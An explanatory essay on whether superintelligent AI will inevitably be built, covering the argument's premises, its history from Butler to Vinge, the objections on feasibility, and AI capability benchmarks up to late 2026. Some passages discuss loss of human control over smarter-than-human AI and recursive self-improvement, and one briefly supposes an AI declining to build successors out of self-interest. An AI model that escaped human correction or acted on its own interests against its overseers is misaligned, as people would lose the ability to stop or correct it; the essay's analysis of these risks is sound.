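# Will Superintelligent AI Be Built? The Argument That Its Stakes Make Development Inevitable

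## The claim and its premises

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive work, including science, engineering, strategy and the design of further AI. Many of the people who build AI, and many who fear it, treat the arrival of superintelligence as settled. Their inevitability argument is that superintelligence is possible and its rewards are enormous, so someone will build it whatever anyone else decides. People who accept this argument tend to stop asking whether to build superintelligence, and ask only who should build it first and how to make it safe.

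### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone than superintelligence, is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides this standard into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories, so a system can excel at mathematics and still fall short. It deliberately leaves out the combined knowledge of all educated people, which no single adult has.

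Superintelligence lies well above that bar, though definitions differ on how far. A petition to halt its development, which CBS News quotes in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a stricter standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI), comparing it with large groups of experts instead of individuals. A machine that outperformed every living scientist but not a well-run research institute would meet the petition's definition but not the stricter one. The difference probably matters little to the inevitability argument, because the machine's owner could run thousands of copies of it as a research institute.

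The US administration uses "Super Intelligence" in a different sense. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that name for everything the law already calls artificial intelligence. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that this covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

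A frontier developer is a company able to train the most capable AI models of its time. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, using vast amounts of data, until the model performs well. Training and running AI both take computing power, or compute, which engineers often measure by counting arithmetic operations. Few companies can afford the compute needed to train frontier models. Borretti (2026), in the essay *On Inevitability*, counts only two frontier developers, both in the same city, and puts the cost of advancing the frontier slightly at hundreds of billions of dollars. This strict count seems to leave out Google.

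Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Fear of losing control is the main reason anyone would want to prevent a technology with such large rewards.

### The argument in steps

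Laid out in full, the argument has five premises and two conclusions.

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. A route to it exists from present systems.
3. The payoffs are enormous.
4. Several rivals, whether companies or states, can pursue those payoffs.
5. No one can stop all of them.
6. So someone will build superintelligence.
7. So safety planning should assume that it is coming.

The first two premises concern nature and engineering, and the other three concern people. Someone could be certain that physics allows superintelligence and that today's methods lead to it, but still doubt the conclusion because they think governments are stronger than the premises imply. Someone else may think governments are hopeless at restraint but doubt that superintelligence is possible or that today's methods will produce it.

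Much of the argument's force comes from the fact that one successful project is enough to make step 6 true, while preventing it requires restraint from everyone capable of building superintelligent AI. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy asked users of the forum LessWrong why people could not simply decide against building it. One answered that every actor able to build it must either choose not to or be prevented, and that prevention requires rules backed by monitoring and force. Another replied that the financial incentives keep growing with the AI's power, "right up to the point of extinction".

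To illustrate the asymmetry with invented numbers, suppose that each capable developer has a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the others. With two developers, the chance that both hold back is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With ten, the chance that all hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real developers do not decide independently, because they watch one another and a single law or treaty can bind many of them. The argument therefore includes step 5 as well as step 4, because having many rivals makes restraint improbable only if nobody has the power to restrain them.

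Step 7 moves from a claim about what will happen to a claim about what people should do about it. It can hold without step 6, because people prepare for many things they think are only likely, and for some they think are unlikely.

People rarely state all seven steps in conversation. In Obsolete, Garrison Lovely reports two short versions from the industry. One is that AGI is just too useful not to build, which relies entirely on the payoffs. The other is that someone less responsible will build it if we do not, which relies on the rivals. Borretti adds a third version, from historical necessity, in which the world is on a set course that ends in superintelligence. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course set by physics and incentives, which human choice can at most delay. Effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement, holds this view without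 qualification. According to Obsolete, its adherents derive the inevitability of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics, and their manifesto says of the economic engine behind it, "This engine cannot be stopped." A determinist of this kind hardly needs steps 4 and 5, because if the course is fixed, it makes little difference how many rivals there are or who polices them.

### Possible, likely, inevitable

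People on both sides often fail to distinguish between the conclusions that superintelligence is possible, likely or inevitable. "Possible" means that the laws of nature allow it and some sequence of work would produce it, though many possible things are never made. "Likely" is a forecast that, given what people will probably choose, it will probably be built. "Inevitable" means that nothing people could feasibly choose would prevent it.

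Inevitability is therefore more than a very high probability. Someone might put the odds of superintelligence at 95% because they expect governments to dither, yet believe those governments could stop it next year if they wanted to. Several people who answered Amy hold roughly this position. One thinks that getting everyone to agree not to build AGI, and to keep to the agreement in private, "seems intractably hard", but grants that people can in theory make that choice together.

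People easily slide from one to the other, and this has consequences when lawmakers do it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, reports that industry witnesses frequently suggested that the development of AI was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the experts who wanted a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study takes this as a sign that he believes in technological inevitability, though on their face his words only predict a political outcome. It is still odd for a senator to make that prediction as if he were an outsider, since senators' votes would help decide whether a pause happens.

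Repeating the claim may also make superintelligence more likely. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that believing AI will transform society creates competitive pressure to be first. That pressure would not make superintelligence inevitable, because it would ease if people stopped believing this.

Even with this distinction, "inevitable" means little without a date. Borretti objects that the word covers the entire future of humanity, and almost anything will happen over that long a period. Human extinction is inevitable too, if only because of thermodynamics. This vagueness lets a speaker get agreement that humans will probably not be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, and then conclude that we may as well build superintelligence today. People accept that they will eventually die without concluding that they may as well die today. Something that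 will happen eventually need not happen soon, and people alive now have some control over whether it does.

Borretti proposes repairing the claim by saying "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Superintelligence is n-inevitable if no feasible choice would prevent it from being built within n years. Someone would then have to claim, for example, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. Borretti thinks both claims are false.

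The claim gets weaker as n grows, since whatever is inevitable within ten years is also inevitable within fifty, but not vice versa. A long enough feasible delay therefore refutes a version of the claim with a deadline. If governments could feasibly maintain a moratorium (an agreed halt to building superintelligence until stated conditions are met) for fifteen years, then superintelligence is not 10-inevitable, even if it remains certain over the next thousand years. Whether the claim holds thus depends heavily on what counts as feasible. A law that a legislature has the votes to pass is clearly feasible, and a sudden change of heart in every ambitious engineer on earth clearly is not. A treaty between distrustful powers falls somewhere in between, and much of the disagreement about inevitability is about how feasible such a treaty is.

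### Butler, Good and Vinge

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, using the name Cellarius, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler observed that machines had advanced much faster than animals and plants, and concluded that humans were creating their own successors. He wrote that it was "simply a question of time" before machines held supremacy over the world, but gave no date beyond "the course of ages". He then called for every machine to be destroyed, and argued that if anyone objected that this was impossible, their objection would prove that human servitude had already begun. This argument anticipates step 5. The letter's playful tone makes it hard to say how much of this Butler meant.

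The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Once a machine was good enough, he wrote, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) gave the better-known statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. The central passage, which Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and these could design better ones still. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent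 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, but did not call any of this inevitable. The century ended without such a machine. Butler's prediction had no deadline, so it could never be checked in this way.

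Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, added the premise about rivals. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing ways of predicting the future stop working. (The word is no longer always used in that sense. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both announced its arrival in 2026, and that the scientist Gary Marcus objected that those making the claim had not defined it.) Vinge listed four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one of them would succeed.

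Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

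This is very nearly the modern argument, and it is conditional. Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen, because machines might be incapable of thought or because brains might have far more computing power than most researchers supposed. The essay treats the Singularity as unavoidable only if it is possible. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also took step 7 of the argument. Having argued that people cannot prevent the Singularity, he urged them to use their freedom to set its initial conditions.

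### Who holds it now

Altman gave the shortest modern version of the claim in 2019, when he told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible", which Obsolete quotes as a Silicon Valley mantra. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes of a "turbulent and inevitable" rite of passage in *The Adolescence of Technology*. *AI's biggest secret* (2025), an essay in Prospect magazine, says that almost everyone in the industry sees the arrival of AGI as inevitable, and objects that the discussion leaves out the word "choice". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same belief in the wording of two corporate essays, which describe a breakthrough as having simply "worked", as if no one had bet money on making it work.

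Some people deny that superintelligence is inevitable. Borretti asks how anything so centralized could be inevitable, and Lovely argues in Obsolete that technology results from deliberate human choices. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, according to Giella. His call makes sense only if a ban could work. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, says that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids both handing power to AIs and something at least as bad.

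Wang's position is less clear. In November 2026 Meta's AI chief called the industry's belief in inevitability "lazy" thinking, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He then wrote that "this path is not inevitable" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Yet he opens the same post by saying that superintelligence "is arriving". He seems to deny that people must hand society over to AI, while more or less taking the technology itself for granted.

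The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Zvi quotes, says that some AI workers want an external force to stop them but feel unable to stop on their own. A single company may well be unable to stop on its own, but that doesn't make development inevitable, because a government might still be able to stop all the companies.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the argument at its first step. It argues that even AGI is impossible, because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If that is right, superintelligence will not be built, however large the payoffs or strong the competition between rivals.

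## Whether superintelligence is possible

General intelligence is possible, because people have it. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, and as far as anyone can tell it obeys the same physical laws as everything else. So some arrangements of ordinary matter can reason, plan and do science. Whether superintelligence is possible depends on whether people could build such an arrangement, and on how far the best possible mind would surpass the human one.

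### From brains to machines

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers two arguments that machines can reach human-level intelligence. One concerns emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. Chalmers starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws. He argues that people can in principle simulate such parts as closely as they like, and that a close enough simulation of a whole brain will behave with human-level intelligence.

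Several well-known thinkers deny one of these steps. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that these processes would still be mechanical, so engineers could build artificial systems that use them too. The philosopher John Searle argues that an emulated brain might have no mind at all. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He thinks the most important remaining objection is that something non-physical affects the brain and that nobody could copy it. He sees little evidence for this, but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

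Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, engineers, who have both, should be able to do it much faster. But evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, so we can infer little from our existence about how often it fails elsewhere. If success did take such luck, engineers could not count on repeating it by trial and error, although, unlike evolution, they can study working brains.

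### Room above the human level

Human brains are probably not close to the best possible minds. Evolution works through small changes, each of which has to help an animal survive and reproduce more or less straight away. The brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on the food the animal can find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in his book Superintelligence (2014) that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilization, because they started one as soon as they were able to.

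Many of the brain's limits don't apply to computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's list of differences between the two, which includes figures.

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of basic components | about 200 cycles per second | about 2 billion cycles per second |
| Speed of internal signals | at most 120 metres per second | 300 million metres per second |
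| Largest size that allows a 10-millisecond round trip | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres |
| Number of components | under 100 billion neurons | no limit near present sizes |

Signal speed limits how large a brain can be. A signal that has to cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds has 5 milliseconds each way, and at 120 metres per second it travels only 60 centimetres in that time. An electronic system with the same time limit could be as big as a dwarf planet.

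Transistors can switch ten million times faster than neurons fire, but this overstates how much faster a machine would think, because a computer may need many operations to do the work of one firing neuron. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a thousand operations per firing. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million firings a second, while a fast neuron fires about a hundred times. The machine would still be 10,000 times faster if it had enough transistors to do as many things at once as a brain does.

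A human-level mind running 10,000 times faster could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, according to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). At a million times faster, it could do about 900 years of intellectual work in an eight-hour day. Software is also easy to copy, and each copy starts with everything the original knew, whereas a new human takes decades to train. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that pool their new knowledge every hour.

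Running a mind faster or copying it helps only if the mind is capable to begin with. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. But if engineers can build a machine that matches a good scientist, speed and copying alone would probably be enough for it to meet the definition of superintelligence, even if none of its individual thoughts were beyond a human. Physics sets a limit, since energy is finite and nothing travels faster than light, but Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near it.

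### From AI to AI++

Chalmers's main argument concerns minds that are better than ours as well as faster. He uses "AI" in a narrow sense, for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. (The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define these terms in a talk. The 2010 paper does define them.) The argument runs:

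1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

All four lines include the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

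The arguments from emulation and evolution support premise 1. Premise 2 depends on whether the method that first produces AI is what Chalmers calls extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning, in which a system improves by training on data, probably is extendible, because developers could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers build today's leading AI systems this way, which favours premise 2.

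Premise 3 is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which Chalmers turns into a proof by induction. If AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than its creator, it can design a still more intelligent AI₂, which can design AI₃, and so on. If the steps are large enough, the series eventually reaches AI++.

The induction works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations (1.1⁴⁹ is about 107). But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. Chalmers thinks that gains are more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences in human ability produce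 big differences in what people design. Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. That is suggestive, but it compares people who shared a civilization, so it is weak evidence about machines improving machines. Evidence on diminishing returns in AI research is more directly relevant. Chalmers adds that even if returns do diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

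### Defeaters

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a global war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People who could build AI+ might not want to, or someone might stop them by legal, financial or military means. An AI+ might also decline to build a successor because its designers made it reluctant, or because it saw that a successor would not be in its interests.

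Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any, and he says that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot rule them out. He therefore concludes that people will be able to build superintelligence, and that they will build it if enough of them want to and nothing gets in the way. Prinz (2013), summarizing the argument, calls AI++ likely but "not quite inevitable".

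The inevitability argument needs much more than this. Its premises about payoffs and rivals amount to the claim that no motivational defeater will last. That claim may be true, but Chalmers's three premises don't support it.

Chalmers considers the argument that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better AI would be enough to produce AI++, even if everyone else were reluctant. He grants that this may well be right if that machine is the first AI+. If other AI+ systems come first, they may be able to control it and prevent it from creating AI++. The period before the first AI+ is therefore especially important, because people who wanted to prevent superintelligence would face the fewest obstacles then.

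He also describes asking cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might prevent AI+. They generally agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. A draft of the book *Ethics and Superintelligence* is similarly pessimistic, and points out that humanity kept building more powerful nuclear weapons after seeing their effects. These are predictions about what governments will want to do, so better evidence about governments could overturn them even if the science stayed the same.

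### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Chalmers's definitions seem to put mice, people and machines on one scale. In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, and François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, both argued against this idea. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that every animal or machine has its own mixture. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are cleverer overall. Kelly concluded that if there is no single scale, it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans".

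One can accept nearly all of this and still expect superintelligence. A machine better than the best humans at physics, law, programming, persuasion and virtually every other kind of cognitive work would be superintelligent under the definition, and nobody would have to combine its abilities into one score. Chalmers also restates his argument without the concept of intelligence. This version requires some ability, such as programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability, and it requires other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to rise along with it. Whether they would is an open question and a real weakness in the argument, because abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines.

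*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, also rejects the single scale, but concludes that if machine minds have an unfamiliar mixture of strengths, we should expect even very capable ones to fail at some tasks that look easy. Neither such a failure nor a brilliant result in one area is enough to show whether a system has outstanding general intelligence.

Chollet's objection is more about a mind's surroundings. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that the environment is currently the bottleneck. He was arguing against the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow quickly. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence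 Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the version he had in mind, in which a "seed AI" slightly better than humans starts designing better AIs and immediately leaves people behind.

Chollet's argument is partly right. A machine with a theory about ageing would still have to wait for mice to age before it could test the theory. But brains clearly matter too. Bostrom notes that a human brain is only about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a chimpanzee raised in a university town does not learn chemistry. A machine could also use existing human culture, since much of it is in writing, and many copies of the machine could develop a culture of their own. So Chollet's argument is a reason to expect slower progress, especially where discoveries need experiments, but it does not rule out superintelligence.

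By 2024 Chollet's objection had narrowed to one method. According to Complexity Digest's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024), he argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would never be truly intelligent, but that other approaches to AI might be. Anyone who makes this objection now has to account for results like the one that Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discuss in their blog *Computational Complexity*. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture on which much of theoretical computer science relied. A critic can still say that this was not true intelligence, but the inevitability argument only requires machines that can do the work. The result does not settle the question of bottlenecks, because mathematics does not require laboratory work.

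### Deutsch on explanation

The physicist David Deutsch raises a nearly opposite objection. In The Beginning of Infinity (2011), he argues that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing. People have it, and it is universal, so they can in principle understand anything that any mind could understand. Deutsch accepts that AGI is possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. But he denies that any machine could surpass people the way people surpass mice. A machine might be faster and have more memory, but people could use the same hardware to extend their own thinking.

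If Deutsch is right, AI++ as Chalmers defines it cannot exist. Superintelligence is still possible in the sense of greatly exceeding the best humans at cognitive work, because speed and copying could be enough for that. If a machine did nine centuries of physics in a day, a person might eventually be able to understand all of it, as Deutsch claims, but would be nine centuries behind at the end of that day. People might keep up by extending their own minds, but they would have to do this before the machine's lead became decisive, and nothing in the theory of explanation guarantees that they would.

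Deutsch also concludes that if creativity is all or nothing, a program that gets steadily better at tasks may be no closer to having it, and AGI will have to wait for a philosophical breakthrough about what creativity is. This would rule out reaching AGI by the present method, along with any predicted date that depends on that method. Evidence from 2026 challenges this view. Anthropic disproved the exponential-time hypothesis separately from OpenAI, and its paper, A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT, reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. A defender of Deutsch could reply that finding an algorithm is different from explaining something, particularly when a computer can check the answer. But if such work does show creativity, the all-or-nothing view implies that these machines already have all of it, and that AGI is much closer than Deutsch expected.

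### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and that reproducing it is therefore possible in principle. But they argue that it is not feasible in practice, and say they have proved this mathematically for any attempt to do it by learning from data.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways humans behave in them, without errors or bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. In symbols, she needs a program A such that

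Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in s, and n measures how complex the situations are. If ten behaviours out of a thousand would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's program must beat that 1% by the margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. She only needs a non-negligible probability of producing such a program on each attempt.

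Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. To show that it is intractable, they connect it to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples that pair a string of bits x with a single bit y, and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The puzzle is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

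The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a learning method solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Feed it samples from the puzzle, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples, repeat this many times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does clearly better than chance, a good program exists. If not, there is none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts its intractability. So no such learning method exists.

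Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle's samples can come from almost any source. A method could learn human behaviour very well but be useless on the puzzle's artificial data, in which case there is no contradiction. For the proof to work, the method would have to learn every kind of pattern, and researchers have known since the 1980s that no efficient method can do that.

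Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The rest of the proof stays the same, but it would then prove that computers cannot feasibly learn to label those photographs, which they have been doing since 2012. It would also prove that they cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

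The published proof's one restriction on the data is that a computer must be able to generate the samples efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows many things no human would ever do, including producing strings scrambled by cryptographic functions designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, and a learning method with suitable built-in assumptions can exploit such regularities. A sound proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that its structure is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that this structure is easy to learn, and agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

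This objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. Even a repaired proof would only cover programs that behave like humans, and a superintelligence does not have to. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without playing like one, and a system can learn by trying solutions and checking which of them work, without copying anybody. So the theorem would at most rule out one method of producing humanlike behavior. Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that anything people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks like a human mind. They expect impressive performance to fail under rigorous tests, so fluent chatbots would not surprise them. But the disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis is real mathematics. It also slightly weakens their claim that the resources needed must become "astronomical", because the hypothesis held that the time needed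 to solve 3-SAT, a well-known NP-hard problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. The time might still grow too fast to be practical.

Van Rooij and colleagues make a better point about the word "inevitable". They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must have a feasible search procedure and an argument that it works. Nobody has that for superintelligence. This is a fair demand of someone who claims certainty, though engineers often have good reason to think a project will probably succeed even when they can't prove it.

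A more recent theorem by the computer scientist Vatsal Sharan and colleagues shows that, under certain formal definitions, an AI system that is both accurate and trusted cannot reason at human level, because some problems will be easy for a person but unsolvable for the system. The proof draws on the work of Gödel and Turing. It does not rule out a superintelligence that sometimes makes mistakes or that people have no good reason to trust, so it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about safety.

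### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the broadest objection. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that a computer can run. Because computers can only execute mathematical models, they conclude, computers will never have general intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the 2026 paper that denies that even AGI is possible, rests on the same idea.

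The solar system is simple enough that a few fixed laws let astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. But in a brain, a living cell or a society, the parts and their relations keep changing, and the system keeps responding to its surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith think training on data does not solve this problem, because it only produces another mathematical model, which is reliable only when new situations resemble those in the training data.

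If they are right, superintelligence on computers is impossible by any method and at any date. But the argument seems to rest too much on the difficulty of prediction. Nobody can predict the weather a month ahead, yet a computer can simulate realistic weather. Similarly, a machine can do a job better than a particular person without predicting what that person would have done. People cannot model complex systems exactly either. Doctors and generals rely on experience, rough rules and correction as they go, and a superintelligence would only have to do this much better than they do.

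Landgrebe and Smith allow that machines can excel in closed, rule-governed domains, so the mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with their view. Conversation is more difficult for them, because they took it as a clear example of something too open-ended for machines to master. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and their developers never wrote a mathematical model of a speaker's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that this is still not mastery, and the mistakes chatbots still make give that answer some support. But they argued that the mathematics prevents such performance, and each new ability machines acquire without an adequate model of the brain makes it less likely that such a model is necessary.

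## How far AI has come and what forecasters expect

The inevitability argument's second premise is that there is a path from present AI systems to superintelligence. Nobody can be certain of this until someone builds it. But the past two years show how fast AI is improving and how much of the research behind it is now done by AI.

### What AI can do

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can do paid work. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The agents get the same instructions and files, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 the figure was 41.3%, according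 to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about the model that achieved it. The best other model in Anthropic's comparison scored 21.3%, so about half of the gain came with this one release.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at roughly PhD level in more than 100 subjects. The best model answered 8.3% correctly when the exam appeared in January 2025, and 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Fable 5.2 now scores 74.2% with tools. Human experts score around 90%, but only in their own fields.

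Models have improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the same conditions, and 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

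Also in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and guided the approach until near the end, when Claude got far ahead of him. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for over 160 years, so on this problem a person working with AI did better than the best people had without it.

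The same kind of system can still fail at counting coffee mugs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right 89% of the time. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

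These questions exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. They show that today's AI falls short of superintelligence, but are weaker evidence that AI cannot get there. A computer checks proofs written in Lean and catches careless slips, and software engineers can run tests. An AI that does research may therefore be able to catch many of its own mistakes, as long as someone or something can check the work.

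### AI research by AI

If AI can do AI research, each improvement may help produce the next, as I. J. Good predicted. In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the industry was "not yet at 'self-improving AI'", but had AI that improved "bits of the next AI".

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes a way to track how much AI contributes to research inside AI labs. The company sorts its own research work by how much of it AI does, using a scale that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. AI "collaborates" when it performs large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the work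 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of it. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

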